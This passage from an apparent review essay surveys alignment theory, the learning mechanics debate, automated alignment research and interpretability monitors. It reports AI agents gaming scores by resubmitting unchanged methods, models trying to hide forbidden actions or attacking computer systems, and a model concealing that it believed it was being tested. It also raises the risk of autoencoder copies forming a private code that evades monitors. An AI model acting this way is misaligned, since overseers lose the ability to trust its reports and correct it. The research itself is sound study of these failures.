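where *K* is the limit on KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data limit the gain because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *N* normal draws is only about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above average.

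With σ = 1, *p* = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.9, and raising *K* above 7.6 doesn't increase that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit rises only to about 4.5.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. Curves based on the square root of ln *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. Nobody knows *p* for a real model, so the theory is more useful for deciding how fast *K* should grow than for setting its value. Each tenfold increase in data justifies raising *K* by about 2.3. The theory also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which excludes the heavy tails that worried Kwa and colleagues.

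Like μP, this derivation gave a quantitative prediction that experiments could contradict. Its result also includes the amount of data, unlike the equivalence of DPO and RLHF, which depends on how well the data cover the possible answers.

### Would an elegant learning algorithm be safe?

Some alignment researchers have hoped, more ambitiously, that principled methods could replace neural networks with a "glass box", a short, elegant learning algorithm that people understand completely. The main objection is that people can understand a learning algorithm without understanding what it learns. The code that trains a language model is already fairly simple, but it produces billions of weights that nobody can read.

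Several mathematical results give reasons to expect this of any powerful learner. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in 2006 that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. A short algorithm can therefore become a powerful predictor only by taking in much complexity as it learns. Blum's speedup theorem shows that for some problems, a much faster program exists for every program that solves them, so there may be no optimal algorithm to derive. A fully compressed description of everything a system knows would look like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression.

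These results don't prove that a capable system must be unintelligible. Legg's theorem concerns the length of the shortest description, and something with a long description can still be easy to read, as an encyclopedia is. Trained networks are also far from fully compressed, since developers routinely shrink them with little loss of performance. An algorithm designed to keep its knowledge organized might remain readable as it grew, though nobody has built one that competes with neural networks.

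A better reply is that understanding an algorithm can help people choose what it optimizes. But a complicated algorithm with the same objective might be just as safe, and a simple one could still produce a system that pursues goals of its own. The objection applies equally to current methods. For example, Muon's derivation may explain why a model trains faster, but it doesn't make the trained model easier to understand.

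### The debate over learning mechanics

A theory of what neural networks learn would help alignment researchers more than an elegant update rule. Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call "learning mechanics". Like mechanics in physics, it would describe how training unfolds and predict overall quantities such as the loss, while other fields would study the details of what a network has learned. In 2026 this proposal started a debate on forums where alignment researchers discuss their work.

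Critics objected that learning mechanics sets aside the hardest question, which is why networks do well on new data. Older theory had tried to answer it by bounding the complexity of the functions a network could learn. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, including Ben Recht of the alchemy dispute, trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the networks memorized nearly all of them. Since the same networks, trained the same way, can fit random labels, a bound that ignores the data can't explain why they do well on new data when trained on real labels.

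Defenders of deep learning theory compared it to physics before the Second World War, when separate theories each explained only a small part of how the sun works. Critics replied that physicists by then already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, and that deep learning theory has nothing comparable.

One critic of deep learning theory partly changed their mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The essay distinguishes two theories of very wide networks. In the better-known one, each weight barely moves during training, so the network never learns new features. In mean-field theory, which scales the network's output differently, the weights move enough for the network to learn features. A related line of work, also called mean-field theory, led to μP, which the essay treats as evidence of a research tradition that produces successful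 predictions. The essay still says that a full theory of why networks generalize is far from established.

In the discussion that followed, a reader doubted that μP could lead to an understanding relevant to safety, and the essay's author agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety. Predicting a good learning rate is very different from predicting whether a model will deceive its users, which is closer to what Soares thinks alignment requires.

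### Automated research on measurable failures

When researchers can measure an alignment failure, they can search for a remedy the same way they search for a better optimizer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for remedies to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods for a small open model, and saw one another's results. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on the outputs of stronger models.

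An agent's score was the geometric mean of its progress on three to five benchmarks, where progress is the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the agent closed. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other scores 0.3, and making no progress on one scores 0 regardless of the other. This made it hard to get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

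Most of the methods adapted published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. For disguised harmful requests, agents combined safety training with edits to an internal direction that controls refusal. For two failures, the agents switched from imitation to preference training once preference training performed better. Some of what the agents used therefore came from theory, especially DPO's loss, but experiments determined where to use it.

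The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which Chen and colleagues collected human ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 humans had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

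Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but an agent that put more effort into cheating might be harder to catch.

The study shows that researchers can make progress without a derivation on failures that have good benchmarks. The study doesn't cover failures that nobody knows how to measure, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Those are the two cases in which alignment researchers most need a reliable explanation of why a method works.

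### Anthropic's change of priorities

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, was supposed to supply such explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work. The team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

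Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Investigators need to find out what models were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because newer models can solve more problems without writing it out. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which translates that activity into text. One copy of a language model learns to describe a set of internal values in words, and another copy learns to reconstruct the values from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true or even readable, since the two copies could in principle develop a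 private code.

In practice the descriptions were readable and became more informative during training. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, which matters more than usual because the training objective doesn't guarantee that the findings are correct.
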